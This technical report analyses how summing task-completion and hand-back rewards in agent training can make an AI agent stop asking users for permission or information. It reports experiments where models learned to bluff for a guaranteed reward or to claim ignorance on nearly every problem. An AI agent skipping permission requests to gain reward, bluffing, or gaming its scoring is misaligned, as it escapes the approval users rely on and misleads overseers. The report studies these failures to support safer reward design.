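# Why a fixed-weight sum of rewards can let task completion crowd out handing control back

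## Two rewards in one number: finishing the task and handing control back

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools. At each step, it might search files, run a command or edit a record, then use the result to choose the next step. Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

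At any step, the agent can stop and ask the user a question. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, built this option as a tool, `ask_user`, which the model calls just as it calls a search tool. An agent prompt in *ReflectPO* (2026), which presents a training method for agents on long tasks, lists three options: use a tool if the information at hand is enough, ask the user for details that no tool can supply, or give the final answer. Commercial products work similarly. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, on Anthropic's coding agent, lists permission requirements for running commands and editing files, and notes that the agent asks for clarification as needed.

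This kind of pause is a hand-back. The agent stops mid-task to ask, report or seek permission, and the user decides what happens next. Hand-backs matter more as agents work alone for longer. The Decoder, a trade publication, reported, based on Anthropic's data, that the longest autonomous work sessions in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

A developer who wants the agent both to finish the task and to hand control back can reward both, usually by adding the two rewards together.

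### Policies, returns and the weight

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action; for a language model, it is the model's output probabilities. An episode is one attempt, from the user's request to the final answer or the cut-off. The return is the reward the agent collects over the episode. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) notes that for tasks that end after a set number of steps, the return is typically the plain sum of the rewards at each step. The expected return averages that sum over the randomness in the model's sampling, the tools' results and the user's replies. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

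With two objectives the reward becomes a reward vector, a list with one entry per objective. Here the entries are the completion reward, which the agent earns by finishing the task correctly, and the hand-back reward, which it earns by handing back, or by handing back at the right moment. The expected return is now a pair of numbers too, and pairs don't rank policies by themselves, since one policy can be ahead on completion and behind on hand-backs. A weighted sum, or linear scalarization, restores a ranking by multiplying each reward by a weight and adding:

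$$R = R_{\text{completion}} + w \cdot R_{\text{hand-back}}$$

Roijers and colleagues require the weights to add up to 1. The version above fixes the completion weight at 1 instead, which changes only the scale, so $w = 0.25$ ranks policies exactly as weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would. The developer can weight each step's rewards or the totals at the end and get the same sum, because multiplication distributes over addition. The result is an ordinary single-reward problem that standard algorithms can handle. However, the developer can no longer tell the two sources of reward apart, because 0.2 earned by handing control back counts the same as 0.2 earned by partial progress on the task.

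Published training runs routinely add several rewards into one number. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek gave equal weight to a reward for correct answers and a reward for correct formatting. In a later stage it added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, because the model had been mixing languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek kept that reward for readability, although its own comparison showed a slight loss of performance. Sun and colleagues added three rewards: one for the task, one for the quality of the agent's questions and one for following the user's stated preferences. The question reward gave a bonus of 0.05 if every question was easy for the user to answer, and subtracted 0.1 or 0.5 for each question that took more effort. Their formula has no visible weights, but the size of each reward acts as one, since a bonus of 0.05 with a weight of 1 is the same as a bonus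 of 1 with a weight of 0.05.

One more term describes which policies are worth choosing between. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. For example:

- Policy A completes 90% of its tasks and hands back at 20% of the moments that call for it, while policy B completes 80% and hands back at 60%. If these are the only two available, both are Pareto-optimal.
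- Policy C completes 75% and hands back at 50%. B beats it on both counts, so C is not Pareto-optimal.

Choosing between A and B involves a trade-off, and the weight $w$ determines which has the higher total reward. Suppose each completed task gives a reward of 1 and the hand-back reward equals the hand-back rate. Then at $w = 0.1$ A totals 0.92 and B 0.86, while at $w = 0.5$ A totals 1.0 and B 1.1. The break-even weight, at which handing back and carrying on give the same expected total, is between these two values.

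### From a total to a change in behaviour

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at each prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and 8 in the experiments of Sun and colleagues). The algorithm computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean from the attempt's total reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the totals spread. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage, meaning those above the group average, more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely (*COPO*, 2025). The original version also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the trained policy's probabilities from moving away from those of a reference model.

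In a group of four attempts at one prompt, completion earns 1 and a hand-back earns 0.2. One attempt does both (1.2), another only finishes the task (1.0), a third only hands back (0.2), and the last does neither (0). Subtracting the mean of 0.6 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.51 gives advantages of roughly +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18. When the reward arrives only at the end, *DeepSeekMath* assigns every token of an attempt the same advantage. The update therefore makes the whole third attempt less likely, including the hand-back that earned 0.2. Whether hand-backs become more common overall depends largely on how often the attempts containing them succeed. The completion reward makes hand-backs more common if most of those attempts succeed, but if most fail, it makes them less common unless the 0.2 is enough to offset the effect.

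Because the procedure divides by the group's spread, the same weight can have a different influence from one group to the next. When all attempts in a group earn the same reward, there is nothing to reinforce. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes the learning signal vanishing when a group's attempts are too alike. A hand-back reward therefore does nothing in a group where no attempt hands back, however large $w$ is.

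Implementation details can also weaken the second reward. Sun and colleagues clip each attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1 before subtracting the mean, so an attempt that already earns 1 for the task gains nothing from the 0.05 bonus.

### Asking for information and asking for permission

So far, "hand-back" has covered two different acts. In Anthropic's developer documentation, *Handle approvals and user input* distinguishes Claude's clarifying questions from its requests for permission to use a tool. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) distinguishes the two by what the agent lacks. In a specification gap, the agent lacks a value that the next operation requires. For example, a payroll agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" may not know which Sarah, how much, or for what reason. In an authority gap, the agent may have every value it needs, but the next step would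 create a binding commitment or a high-impact change that the user has not explicitly approved.

Getting missing information from a user is different from getting permission to act. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that asks why a customer wants to cancel. The answer supplies a fact that the company's policy requires, but it does not authorize the cancellation. For that, the system displays the exact action and waits for a confirmation, which covers that action only once. The labelling rules in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, also separate the two situations. A request to clean up a Gmail account could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing, so the right response is to ask which. For an irreversible action with serious consequences, the right response may be to request confirmation, decline, or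 do only the safe parts.

An agent makes an information hand-back when it asks for something it needs to do the task properly, and a permission hand-back when it asks for approval or stops at a limit. The two kinds relate to the completion reward in opposite ways.

Information often raises the chance of success. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed details from task instructions and then supplied them at fixed points while the agent worked. They scored agents on a benchmark of short tool-use tasks by the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds. Agents that never learned the missing goal scored 0.40. Those that received it a tenth of the way in scored 0.78, close to the 0.80 of agents that had full instructions from the start, but receiving it 70% of the way in no longer helped (0.39). When the missing detail was an input, such as an unspecified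 data source, the score fell more gradually, from 0.46 when the answer came early to 0.25 when it came 90% of the way in, which is below the 0.33 of agents that never got it.

These figures measure only the value of an answer, because the experimenters inserted the answers themselves. The agents spent no turns on questions and could not ask bad ones. In a companion test of 100 sessions per model, where the agents decided for themselves whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two models that asked did so for the first time around the midpoint on average, too late for most of the benefit where the goal was missing. The results still show that completion reward alone can favour an information hand-back, provided it comes early and someone answers. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports higher task success from training models to ask clarifying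 questions.

Asking for permission is different because an approval usually contains no fact that the agent needs to finish the task. At best, asking delays the agent by a turn. If the user refuses, a scorer that measures only completion records a failure. Kapoor and colleagues, cited by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, observe that graders for web agents don't distinguish between abstaining and exposing the user's credit card details, since both score zero. But if a scorer counts an unapproved action as a failed task, approval becomes part of completing the task, and the conflict largely goes away.

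Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian go further and argue that, under most current scoring, guessing a missing value has an expected score at least as good as asking for it. That looks too strong as a general rule for cases where an agent hands back control to get information. It holds where asking uses up one of a limited number of turns or where nobody is there to reply, as in many benchmarks. Where a simulated user answers promptly, as in the training environment of Sun and colleagues, asking early can raise the completion reward enough to offset the turn it uses.

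An agent can make too many hand-backs of either kind. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes the aim as a balance, because an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that always pushes through risks misreading what the user intended. So we need to know why hand-backs fell before we call the fall a loss. For example, an agent that has learned to find the right database by itself has less reason to ask about it. Crowding out refers only to a fall that another reward causes and that a reduced need for hand-backs does not explain.

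### What it means for completion rewards to grow

"Completion rewards grow" can describe three different changes, and they don't have the same effect.

If the developer raises the completion reward from 1 to 10 and leaves the hand-back reward alone, policies rank exactly as they would if $w$ were cut to a tenth. The larger reward also multiplies any gain or loss in expected completion reward that a hand-back causes. If an early question raises the chance of success by 0.38 (the gap that Gulati and colleagues found for a missing goal, read loosely as a success probability), it adds 0.38 to the expected completion reward when success earns 1 and 3.8 when success earns 10. If a request for permission lowers the chance of success by 0.1, the expected loss grows from 0.1 to 1. Raising the completion reward therefore strengthens the incentive to ask for needed information and weakens the incentive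 to ask for permission.

Longer tasks may accumulate more reward when the developer rewards intermediate steps as well as the final result. *DeepSeekMath* describes such a scheme, in which the advantage of each token is the sum of the normalized rewards of the steps that follow it. Suppose each correct step carries a reward of 0.1. An agent that stops for good halfway through a 10-step task forfeits 0.5, and one that stops halfway through a 100-step task forfeits 5, but both receive the same single reward for handing back control. The agent loses far less if the user answers and it resumes. A long task may also contain more moments that call for a hand-back, each with its own reward. If the only completion reward is a single one at the end, a longer task does not by itself increase it.

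The expected completion reward can also grow because the agent succeeds more often, even if the reward per success stays the same. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while the reward rule stayed the same. For an agent that gets a reward of 1 per success, the same improvement would raise the expected completion reward of carrying on from 0.156 to 0.779. A stop that ends the episode would then forfeit about five times as much expected reward, even with the weights unchanged. This growth is limited because the success rate can't exceed 100%, whereas rewards per task and task length have no such limit.

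The question is whether, with $w$ fixed, these kinds of growth predictably reduce hand-backs, and under which conditions they don't. The report starts with the arithmetic of a single decision, which gives the weight at which an agent stops handing back. It then explains why a weighted sum may be unable to reach some balances at any weight, and how the weight a developer writes down can differ from the one the training algorithm applies. Experiments with several rewards, and with models trained to ask or to decline, show how far these predictions hold. The report ends with how to test whether completion reward causes an observed fall in hand-backs, and how to choose a training method that prevents it.

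## Calculating the weight at which an agent stops handing back

Consider an agent at one point in a task, where it can either carry on alone or hand back. If it carries on, it succeeds with probability $p$. If it hands back, the chance of a success that the scorer credits is $q$. This second probability allows for whatever may follow the pause: the user may supply a missing fact, refuse permission or never reply. Success earns $R$, and a hand-back earns $w$ (a hand-back reward of 1 multiplied by the weight). On average, carrying on is worth $pR$ and handing back is worth $qR + w$, so the agent earns more by handing back when

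$$w > (p - q)R$$

The right-hand side is the break-even weight. It equals the completion reward that the agent can expect to lose by handing back. With $w = 0.3$ and $q = 0.2$, three cases come out as follows:

| $R$ | $p$ | Break-even weight | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Hand back |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Carry on |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Carry on |

Starting from the values in the first row, handing back stops being worthwhile if either the agent gets better at the task or the developer doubles the reward for success.

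When $q$ exceeds $p$, the break-even weight is negative, so the agent does better by handing back even if the hand-back itself earns nothing. If we again loosely read the gap that Gulati and colleagues found for a missing goal as a difference in success probability, the break-even weight is −0.38 with $R = 1$. A developer could penalize the question by up to 0.38 and asking would still be worthwhile.

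If the hand-back ends the episode without a success, $q$ is 0 and the rule becomes $w > pR$. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) sets up abstention this way: the model can stop partway through its reasoning, a fallback takes over, and the attempt earns a fixed reward that the developer tunes to control how often the model stops. Training a model to say "I don't know" involves the same decision. TruthRL, a widely used method, gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that declining earns more on average than answering only if the chance of a correct answer is below one half. The break-even rule gives the same threshold. Adding 1 to all three rewards doesn't change which choice is better, and it makes success worth 2, declining 1 and an error 0, so declining is better when $1 > 2p$.

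*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested the comparison in GRPO training. It set an option with a guaranteed reward $b$ against an attempt that earns $r$ with probability $p$, and predicted that the guaranteed option would take over when $b > pr$. In one of the seven conditions, a small model answered grade-school mathematics problems, losing $\lambda$ for each wrong answer and scoring zero for "I don't know". The predicted switch is at $\lambda = p/(1-p)$, which is about 2.3 for a model that starts at 70.1% accuracy. With a penalty near 9, both runs ended with the model claiming ignorance on almost every problem. With a penalty near 3, just past the predicted switch, the model kept answering in the only run. Across all seven conditions, the guaranteed option never took over in a run where the attempt was initially worth more. The rule was less reliable when the guaranteed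 option was initially worth only slightly more, because $p$ changes during training. These runs used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, and dividing by it would shift the threshold.

### Why more weight on completion cannot increase hand-backs

The same logic extends from one decision to a whole policy. Let $C$ be a policy's expected completion return at the original rewards, and let $H$ be its expected hand-back return before weighting. The developer multiplies all completion rewards by $m$ and keeps $w$ fixed at some positive value, so training looks for the policy with the highest $mC + wH$. Suppose policy 1 is best at $m_1$ and policy 2 is best at a larger multiplier $m_2$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own multiplier:

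$$m_1C_1 + wH_1 \ge m_1C_2 + wH_2$$

$$m_2C_2 + wH_2 \ge m_2C_1 + wH_1$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the hand-back terms and leaves $(m_2 - m_1)(C_2 - C_1) \ge 0$. Since $m_2$ is larger than $m_1$, $C_2$ is at least as large as $C_1$. The first inequality then gives $w(H_1 - H_2) \ge m_1(C_2 - C_1) \ge 0$, so $H_2$ is no larger than $H_1$. Raising the weight from $m_1$ to $m_2$ therefore cannot lower the best policy's completion return or raise its hand-back return.

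The proof doesn't depend on how many steps the task has or why the agent hands back. It also doesn't show that $H$ must fall as $m$ rises. Where an early question raises the chance of success, the best policy asks at every value of $m$. A larger completion reward widens the margin in favour of asking, but $H$ stays the same because the policy was already asking.

The result assumes exact optimization, meaning that policies 1 and 2 are the best available, but real training stops at whatever policy the updates reach. A KL penalty also weakens the result, because it adds a third term to the total. The same steps still show that completion return does not fall, but they only show that the sum of the other two terms does not rise, so hand-back return could go up if the penalty went up by more.

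The tasks, users and scorer must also stay the same, because otherwise $C$ and $H$ are different functions before and after.

Finally, the same multiplier must apply to all completion rewards. Suppose half of an agent's tasks lack a detail, and asking for it raises the chance of success by 0.3. In the other half, nobody is there to reply, and asking lowers the chance by 0.5. The agent can't tell which kind of task it has. With $R = 1$ on every task and $w = 0.05$, asking changes the expected total by $0.15 - 0.25 + 0.05 = -0.05$, so the agent doesn't ask. If the developer doubles the reward only on the tasks with a missing detail, the change becomes $0.30 - 0.25 + 0.05 = +0.10$, so the larger completion reward makes the agent hand back more often.

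### Larger rewards and longer tasks

The proof applies directly when a developer raises the reward per success. The break-even weight is proportional to $R$, so a developer who multiplies the completion reward by 10 also has to multiply $w$ by 10 to keep every decision the same.

The proof does not cover longer tasks, because the tasks themselves have changed. The rule for one decision still works if we replace $pR$ and $qR$ with the completion reward the agent expects to collect from that point on under each choice. Take the earlier example of 0.1 for each correct step, and suppose that the agent would get every remaining step right and that a user refuses one permission request in ten, which ends the task. Asking then lowers the expected completion reward by 0.05 halfway through the 10-step task and by 0.5 halfway through the 100-step task. A weight of 0.3 is enough in the short task, but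 in the long task it is too small until fewer than 30 steps remain. Under this kind of reward, the first requests the agent drops are the early ones in long tasks, which is a problem if the user would have wanted to object early.

If the agent instead receives a single reward $R$ at the end of the task, a refusal forfeits at most $R$, however long the task is. The break-even weight for a stop that ends the episode is $pR$, and longer tasks usually have a lower $p$, so they can make handing back *more* attractive.

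### When the agent gets better at the task

An agent can stop handing back because it gets better at the task, even if the rewards don't change. The rule can be rearranged to show that the agent hands back as long as $p < q + w/R$. In the first row of the table, that limit is 0.5. If the agent's $p$ rises from 0.4 to 0.6 during training, it passes the limit, and carrying on is the better option from then on.

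How much this matters depends on whether $q$ rises too. Suppose a user approves 90% of requests and the agent then resumes with the same skill. Then $q = 0.9p$, and as $p$ goes from 0.4 to 0.8, the break-even weight (with $R = 1$) rises only from 0.04 to 0.08. If the agent instead stops for good and receives no credit, the break-even weight is ten times as large, rising from 0.4 to 0.8.

A comparison by Bottman and Oblomkov nearly isolates the effect. They had a model with 3 billion parameters judge whether a goal follows from a list of facts and rules. When the goal did not follow, the model could claim that it did and earn $b$ for certain, or try to show that it did not and earn $r$ if a checker accepted the demonstration. The certain option is a bluff rather than a hand-back, but as in the hand-back case, it pays a fixed reward while the reward for the alternative depends on skill. In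 control runs, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's starting success rate, so that improvement earned nothing extra.

They then set $b$ so that an attempt was initially worth 95% as much as the certain option. In all four runs with the checker, attempts first became rarer, then recovered to between 68% and 85% of these puzzles as the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. In all four lottery runs, the bluff took over. Both groups started with the same expected rewards, so the difference comes from the chance to improve. When an attempt was initially worth only 80% as much as the certain option, the bluff took over in the runs with the checker too, because attempts died out before the model had improved enough to make them worth more.

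For an information hand-back, the developer often wants this kind of decline. The payroll agent that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe, for example, doesn't know which Sarah should get a bonus. If the agent learns to find the answer in the staff directory, $p$ rises towards $q$ and it no longer needs to ask, so the fall in questions isn't crowding out.

Even if the same agent identifies the right Sarah and the right amount every time, it might still lack the user's approval for the payment. If the scorer credits unapproved payments, greater skill raises $p$ until the agent earns more by skipping the request. It then hands back less often, although its need for approval hasn't changed. If the scorer gives unapproved payments no credit, $p$ is 0 for an agent that carries on without asking, however skilled it is. The break-even weight is then $-qR$, so no hand-back reward is necessary.

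Whether a reward that varies with $p$ helps depends on whether it rises or falls as $p$ rises. Pan and colleagues derive $1 - 2p$ as the best reward for declining, which is positive on questions the model usually gets wrong and negative on those it usually gets right. With this reward the break-even point would stay at one half, since $1 - 2p$ exceeds $2p - 1$ only when $p$ is below one half, but the difference between the two options would double on both sides. Putting the new reward directly into GRPO slightly lowered accuracy in their test, so their method keeps the fixed reward of 0 and adds $1 - 2p$ to the advantage of each attempt that declines. Either way, training favours declining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones, which makes sense for questions of knowledge. Applied to permission requests, the same formula would penalize a skilled agent for asking.

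### Rules that charge for asking

Much of the literature on clarifying questions penalizes asking instead of rewarding it. Replacing $w$ with $-c$ in the break-even rule gives the condition $(q - p)R > c$, so the agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the penalty for the question. *Value of Information* (2026) uses this rule with a fixed penalty per question, and *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes a similar threshold as a one-step special case. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) asks if and only if the value of asking, minus the penalty, exceeds the value of acting at once. According to *Act or Clarify?* (2026), uncertainty and stakes combine in such decisions through expected regret. This is the loss that the best available action risks compared with what full information would allow, so an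 agent that is unsure about something trivial has little reason to ask.

Penalizing questions reverses the result about growing completion rewards. If $w$ is negative in the proof above, the last step gives $H_2 \ge H_1$, where $H$ now counts questions. An agent penalized for asking therefore asks at least as often when the completion reward grows, because the same penalty is smaller relative to that reward. An agent rewarded for asking asks no more often than it did before the completion reward grew. At any given $R$, the agent rewarded for asking still asks at least as often as the penalized one.

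The reward that He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, used to train a simulated household robot shows this well. Before helping a person, the robot decides whether to ask what the person wants. With $c$ as the cost of asking, the reward is:

| | Question necessary | Question unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | $1 - c$ | $-c$ |
| Robot acts | $-1$ | $1$ |

Let $s$ be the chance that the question is unnecessary. Acting is worth $2s - 1$ on average and asking is worth $1 - s - c$, so the robot should ask when $s < (2 - c)/3$. Even at $c = 0$, it should ask only if it is less than two-thirds sure of what to do, because when a question is unnecessary the robot loses the 1 it would have earned by acting. At $c = 0.5$ the limit on $s$ is 0.5. If the developer multiplies every completion term by 5 and leaves $c$ alone, the limit rises to about 0.63, so the robot should ask *more* often.

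He and colleagues also trained a version whose loss balances a penalty for interrupting a person against a penalty for acting wrongly. The loss is lowest when the robot asks whenever the chance of an error exceeds the interruption penalty divided by the error penalty. This is the same break-even rule, assuming that an answer guarantees success ($q = 1$).

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a threshold for a small model that can pass its task to a stronger one. The small model keeps an estimate $B_t$ of its own chance of success and updates it as it works. At step $t$ of $T$, the rule is to hand over when

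$$B_t < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}$$

where $q$ is the stronger model's chance of success, $\gamma$ the cost of the hand-over, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $\kappa$ the cost of each further step. Without the last term, this is $(q - p)R > c$ in different letters. The last term makes handing over more attractive early on, while the small model still has many steps to pay for.

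This rule compares handing over now with never handing over, so it ignores the option of waiting. In a simulation with $q = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.15$, $L = 1$ and a cost of 0.002 for each of 40 steps, the threshold at the first step is 0.828. The small model's chance of success starts at only 0.60, so the rule handed over 62% of the tasks after a single step and 68% overall. A rule that also considered later opportunities to hand over did so on 40% of tasks, with higher accuracy (96.0% against 93.4%) and at lower cost. Waiting added little cost in this simulation and brought new evidence. Waiting would be a worse idea in the situation Gulati and colleagues studied, where an answer about a missing goal lost its value as the work went on. In their experiments $q$ fell over time, whereas Shaikh holds it constant.

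The rule also depends on a good estimate of $p$. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the rate of hand-overs fell from 47% to 37%. The model kept the tasks that it was wrongly confident about. Estimating $q$ was also a problem in a test with real coding models. The larger model solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 55.7% of those that the smaller one had failed, so the overall figure overstates the gain from handing over the tasks that the smaller model fails. A user may likewise struggle most with the questions that the agent finds hardest.

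### When the weight is too high

A developer who has seen hand-backs disappear may raise $w$. Once $w$ exceeds $R$, the agent earns more reward by handing back than by finishing a task it was certain to complete. Problems start at much lower weights, because when handing back loses no completion reward, the break-even weight is 0 and any positive $w$ favors handing back.

For permission requests, a flat hand-back reward may have no good value. Suppose an agent would finish 90% of its tasks without asking. Users refuse a third of requests to take risky actions, so asking lowers its success to 60%. They almost always approve routine actions, so asking about those lowers it only to 88%. With $R = 1$, the agent asks about risky actions only if $w$ is above 0.3, but it asks about routine ones as soon as $w$ is above 0.02. Any weight large enough to make it ask about risky actions is therefore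 at least 15 times the break-even weight for routine ones, where asking is unnecessary. If the agent can ask repeatedly, ten routine questions at $w = 0.3$ earn 3, three times the reward for finishing the task.

The *PACT* reward avoids this because an unnecessary question earns no credit and is still penalized. However, someone or something has to label which questions were necessary. He and colleagues used an automated judge that compared the robot's choices with the simulated person's hidden needs. They also measured over-asking with a score that divides accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking must be right more than 90% of the time to score higher when it asks a question at every second step. The score suits hand-backs that seek information, but it would count every permission request as over-asking, since an approval doesn't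 make the robot more accurate.

Even a reward that depends on need can be too large. In another of their settings, Bottman and Oblomkov trained two code models to judge programs. Calling a program buggy earned a reward only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed, so this verdict never earned anything on correct programs. When a bug report was worth three times the certain reward for answering "correct", after allowing for failed attempts, the share of correct programs the models recognized fell over training from 80% to 45% for one and from 74% to 52% for the other. There was no such fall at twice the certain reward. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the fall to training on buggy programs, which also shifts the model's verdict on correct ones. They trained each model only once at each level, so the exact figures are uncertain. The same mechanism would apply to hand-backs,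 so a large reward for necessary requests could also increase unnecessary ones.

A fixed weight can also be too high early in training and too low later, since $p$ starts low and rises. *KARL* (2026) reports that the +1, 0, −1 reward can cause so much abstention early on that the policy collapses. Once the model declines on every attempt in a group, there is nothing to reinforce, and learning stops before the model is good enough for answering to be worthwhile. Adjusting the reward for declining may not help much. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining TruthRL models with different values for this reward barely changed the share of questions they answered.

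## Checking whether a weighted sum can reach the wanted balance

The break-even rule compares two options, but a developer often wants an agent somewhere between one that never hands back control and one that hands it back whenever it can. According to a long-standing argument in multi-objective reinforcement learning, a weighted sum may not produce that middle policy at any weight.

Three policies are enough to show the problem. Suppose they are the only ones available, and that the hand-back reward equals the share of suitable moments at which the agent hands back:

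| Policy | Completion | Hand-back | Total at $w = 0.3$ | Total at $w = 0.5$ | Total at $w = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

All three policies are Pareto-optimal. But B's total exceeds A's only if $w$ is above 0.75, and it exceeds C's only if $w$ is below 1/3. No weight meets both conditions, so B never has the highest total. A has the highest total when $w$ is below 0.5, and C has the highest when $w$ is above 0.5. A developer who wants the policy to hand back control at 40% of suitable moments therefore gets one that does so either at every suitable moment or at none of them.

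The jump also makes the result fragile when completion rewards grow. If the developer doubles the completion reward, the three completion returns become 1.8, 1.2 and 0.8, and the jump from A to C moves to $w = 1.0$. A weight of 0.6, which selected C before, now selects A. An increase of just over 20% is enough to move the jump past 0.6.

This happens because the completion lost per unit of hand-back falls as hand-back increases. Moving from A to B gives up 0.3 of completion for 0.4 of hand-back, or 0.75 per unit. Moving from B to C gives up 0.2 for another 0.6, or about 0.33 per unit. Any weight on hand-back large enough to justify the first move is therefore more than enough to justify the second. The loss per unit might fall like this if the first pause in a task did most of the damage, perhaps because the agent lost its place, and later pauses added little.

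If B completed 80% of its tasks instead of 60%, the first hand-backs would lose 0.25 of completion reward per unit, and later ones about 0.67. Every weight between those two values would select B. Doubling the completion reward would move the range to between 0.5 and about 1.33. A weight of 0.6 lies in both ranges, so at that weight the hand-back rate would stay at 40% after the doubling.

### Supported points and the word "convex"

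On a chart with completion on the horizontal axis and hand-back on the vertical axis, all outcomes with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weight. The best policy is the last available outcome the line touches as it slides up and to the right. At $w = 0.5$, the line through A and C also passes through (0.7, 0.4). B has the same hand-back rate as that point but a completion of only 0.6, so it lies below the line. Changing the weight tilts the line so that it last touches A alone or C alone, but never B.

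A Pareto-optimal outcome is a supported point if it is the best choice for at least one set of weights, which means such a line can rest on it. A and C are supported points, but B is not.

Asking whether an outcome is supported avoids some difficulties with the word "convex", which many writers use when they say that weighted sums find only the "convex" parts of the Pareto front. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define an object as convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. That definition suits the whole region of attainable outcomes better than the curve along its edge. Where the region bulges outward, a mathematics textbook would call the edge, drawn as the graph of a function, *concave*. Roijers and colleagues also warn that "convex hull" has a special meaning in this field, where it covers only the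 outcomes that are best for some weight, whereas the hull in geometry goes all the way round the region.

### How the argument became standard

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that turning several rewards into one number has fundamental limitations as a way of finding Pareto-optimal policies. They supported this with three test problems whose Pareto fronts were known. The survey by Roijers and colleagues gives an example from mining. One site yields only the first of two minerals, another yields only the second, and a third yields smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even though it is not the most valuable at any pair of prices.

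Van Moffaert and colleagues tested the argument on Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine searches a grid for one of ten treasures. Treasures farther from the start are worth more but take longer to reach. The two objectives are treasure value and speed, and the best route to each treasure is Pareto-optimal. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every situation. It kept a separate estimate for each objective and chose actions by their weighted sum. With 11 weight settings and 50 repeated trials, the agent learned two of the ten optimal policies, going to the nearest treasure and going to the farthest. It learned eight when it chose actions using the Chebyshev function, a nonlinear score based on the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal outcome.

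Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, repeated the comparison with standardized software, the same 11 weight settings and 10 random seeds. The weighted sum again found only the two extreme policies. The Chebyshev function found three policies this time, and Pareto Q-learning, which keeps many trade-offs at once and needs no weights, found nine. Hypervolume, a common summary measure, barely reflected this gap. It measures the area of outcomes that the discovered policies match or beat, and the weighted sum's two extremes scored 777.66 out of a possible 801.84, or 97%, with no policies between them.

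The point where the submarine switches follows from the same arithmetic as A and C. Both studies discounted rewards by 10% for each step of delay. Shah and Jeewa list the discounted returns for treasure and time as (1, −1) for the nearest treasure and (18.61, −8.64) for the farthest. Their weighted sums tie when the weight on treasure is about 0.303 and the weight on time is 0.697. If the treasure weight goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, four settings fall below the tie and seven above it. Van Moffaert and colleagues report the same split, with one policy at seven of the settings and the other at four.

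The weighted sum did better on problems where supported points are more common. In Shah and Jeewa's second test, an agent collected three kinds of object in a four-room building. Across 64 weight settings, the weighted sum found more trade-offs than the Chebyshev function (12 against 9 in their table of results, 14 against 11 in their discussion). So the result from Deep Sea Treasure, where every intermediate policy is unsupported, doesn't carry over to every problem. The true front for the four-room problem is unknown, so the counts don't show how much either method missed.

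### What randomized policies change

The Q-learning agents in these tests settle on the highest-scoring action, so apart from deliberate exploration they always do the same thing in the same situation. A language model samples its output from probabilities, which undermines the argument about B.

Suppose the agent follows A in 60% of episodes and C in the other 40%. Its expected returns are

$$0.6 \times (0.9,\ 0) + 0.4 \times (0.4,\ 1.0) = (0.7,\ 0.4)$$

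This gives the same hand-back rate as B with 0.1 more completion. An even split gives (0.65, 0.5), which beats B on both objectives. Once mixtures are available, B is no longer Pareto-optimal, so it was correct for the weighted sum not to select it. Similarly, in Deep Sea Treasure, an even mix of the nearest and farthest treasures returns about (9.8, −4.8) on average. That beats one intermediate treasure, at (6.78, −7.46), on both value and time.

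The survey by Roijers and colleagues already contained this result. They describe mixture policies, which pick one deterministic policy at random and follow it throughout. Mixing neighbouring supported policies can reach every point on the straight edges between them, and no policy can reach a point beyond those edges. They conclude that the full Pareto front is necessary only when both the scoring function may be nonlinear and only deterministic policies are acceptable.

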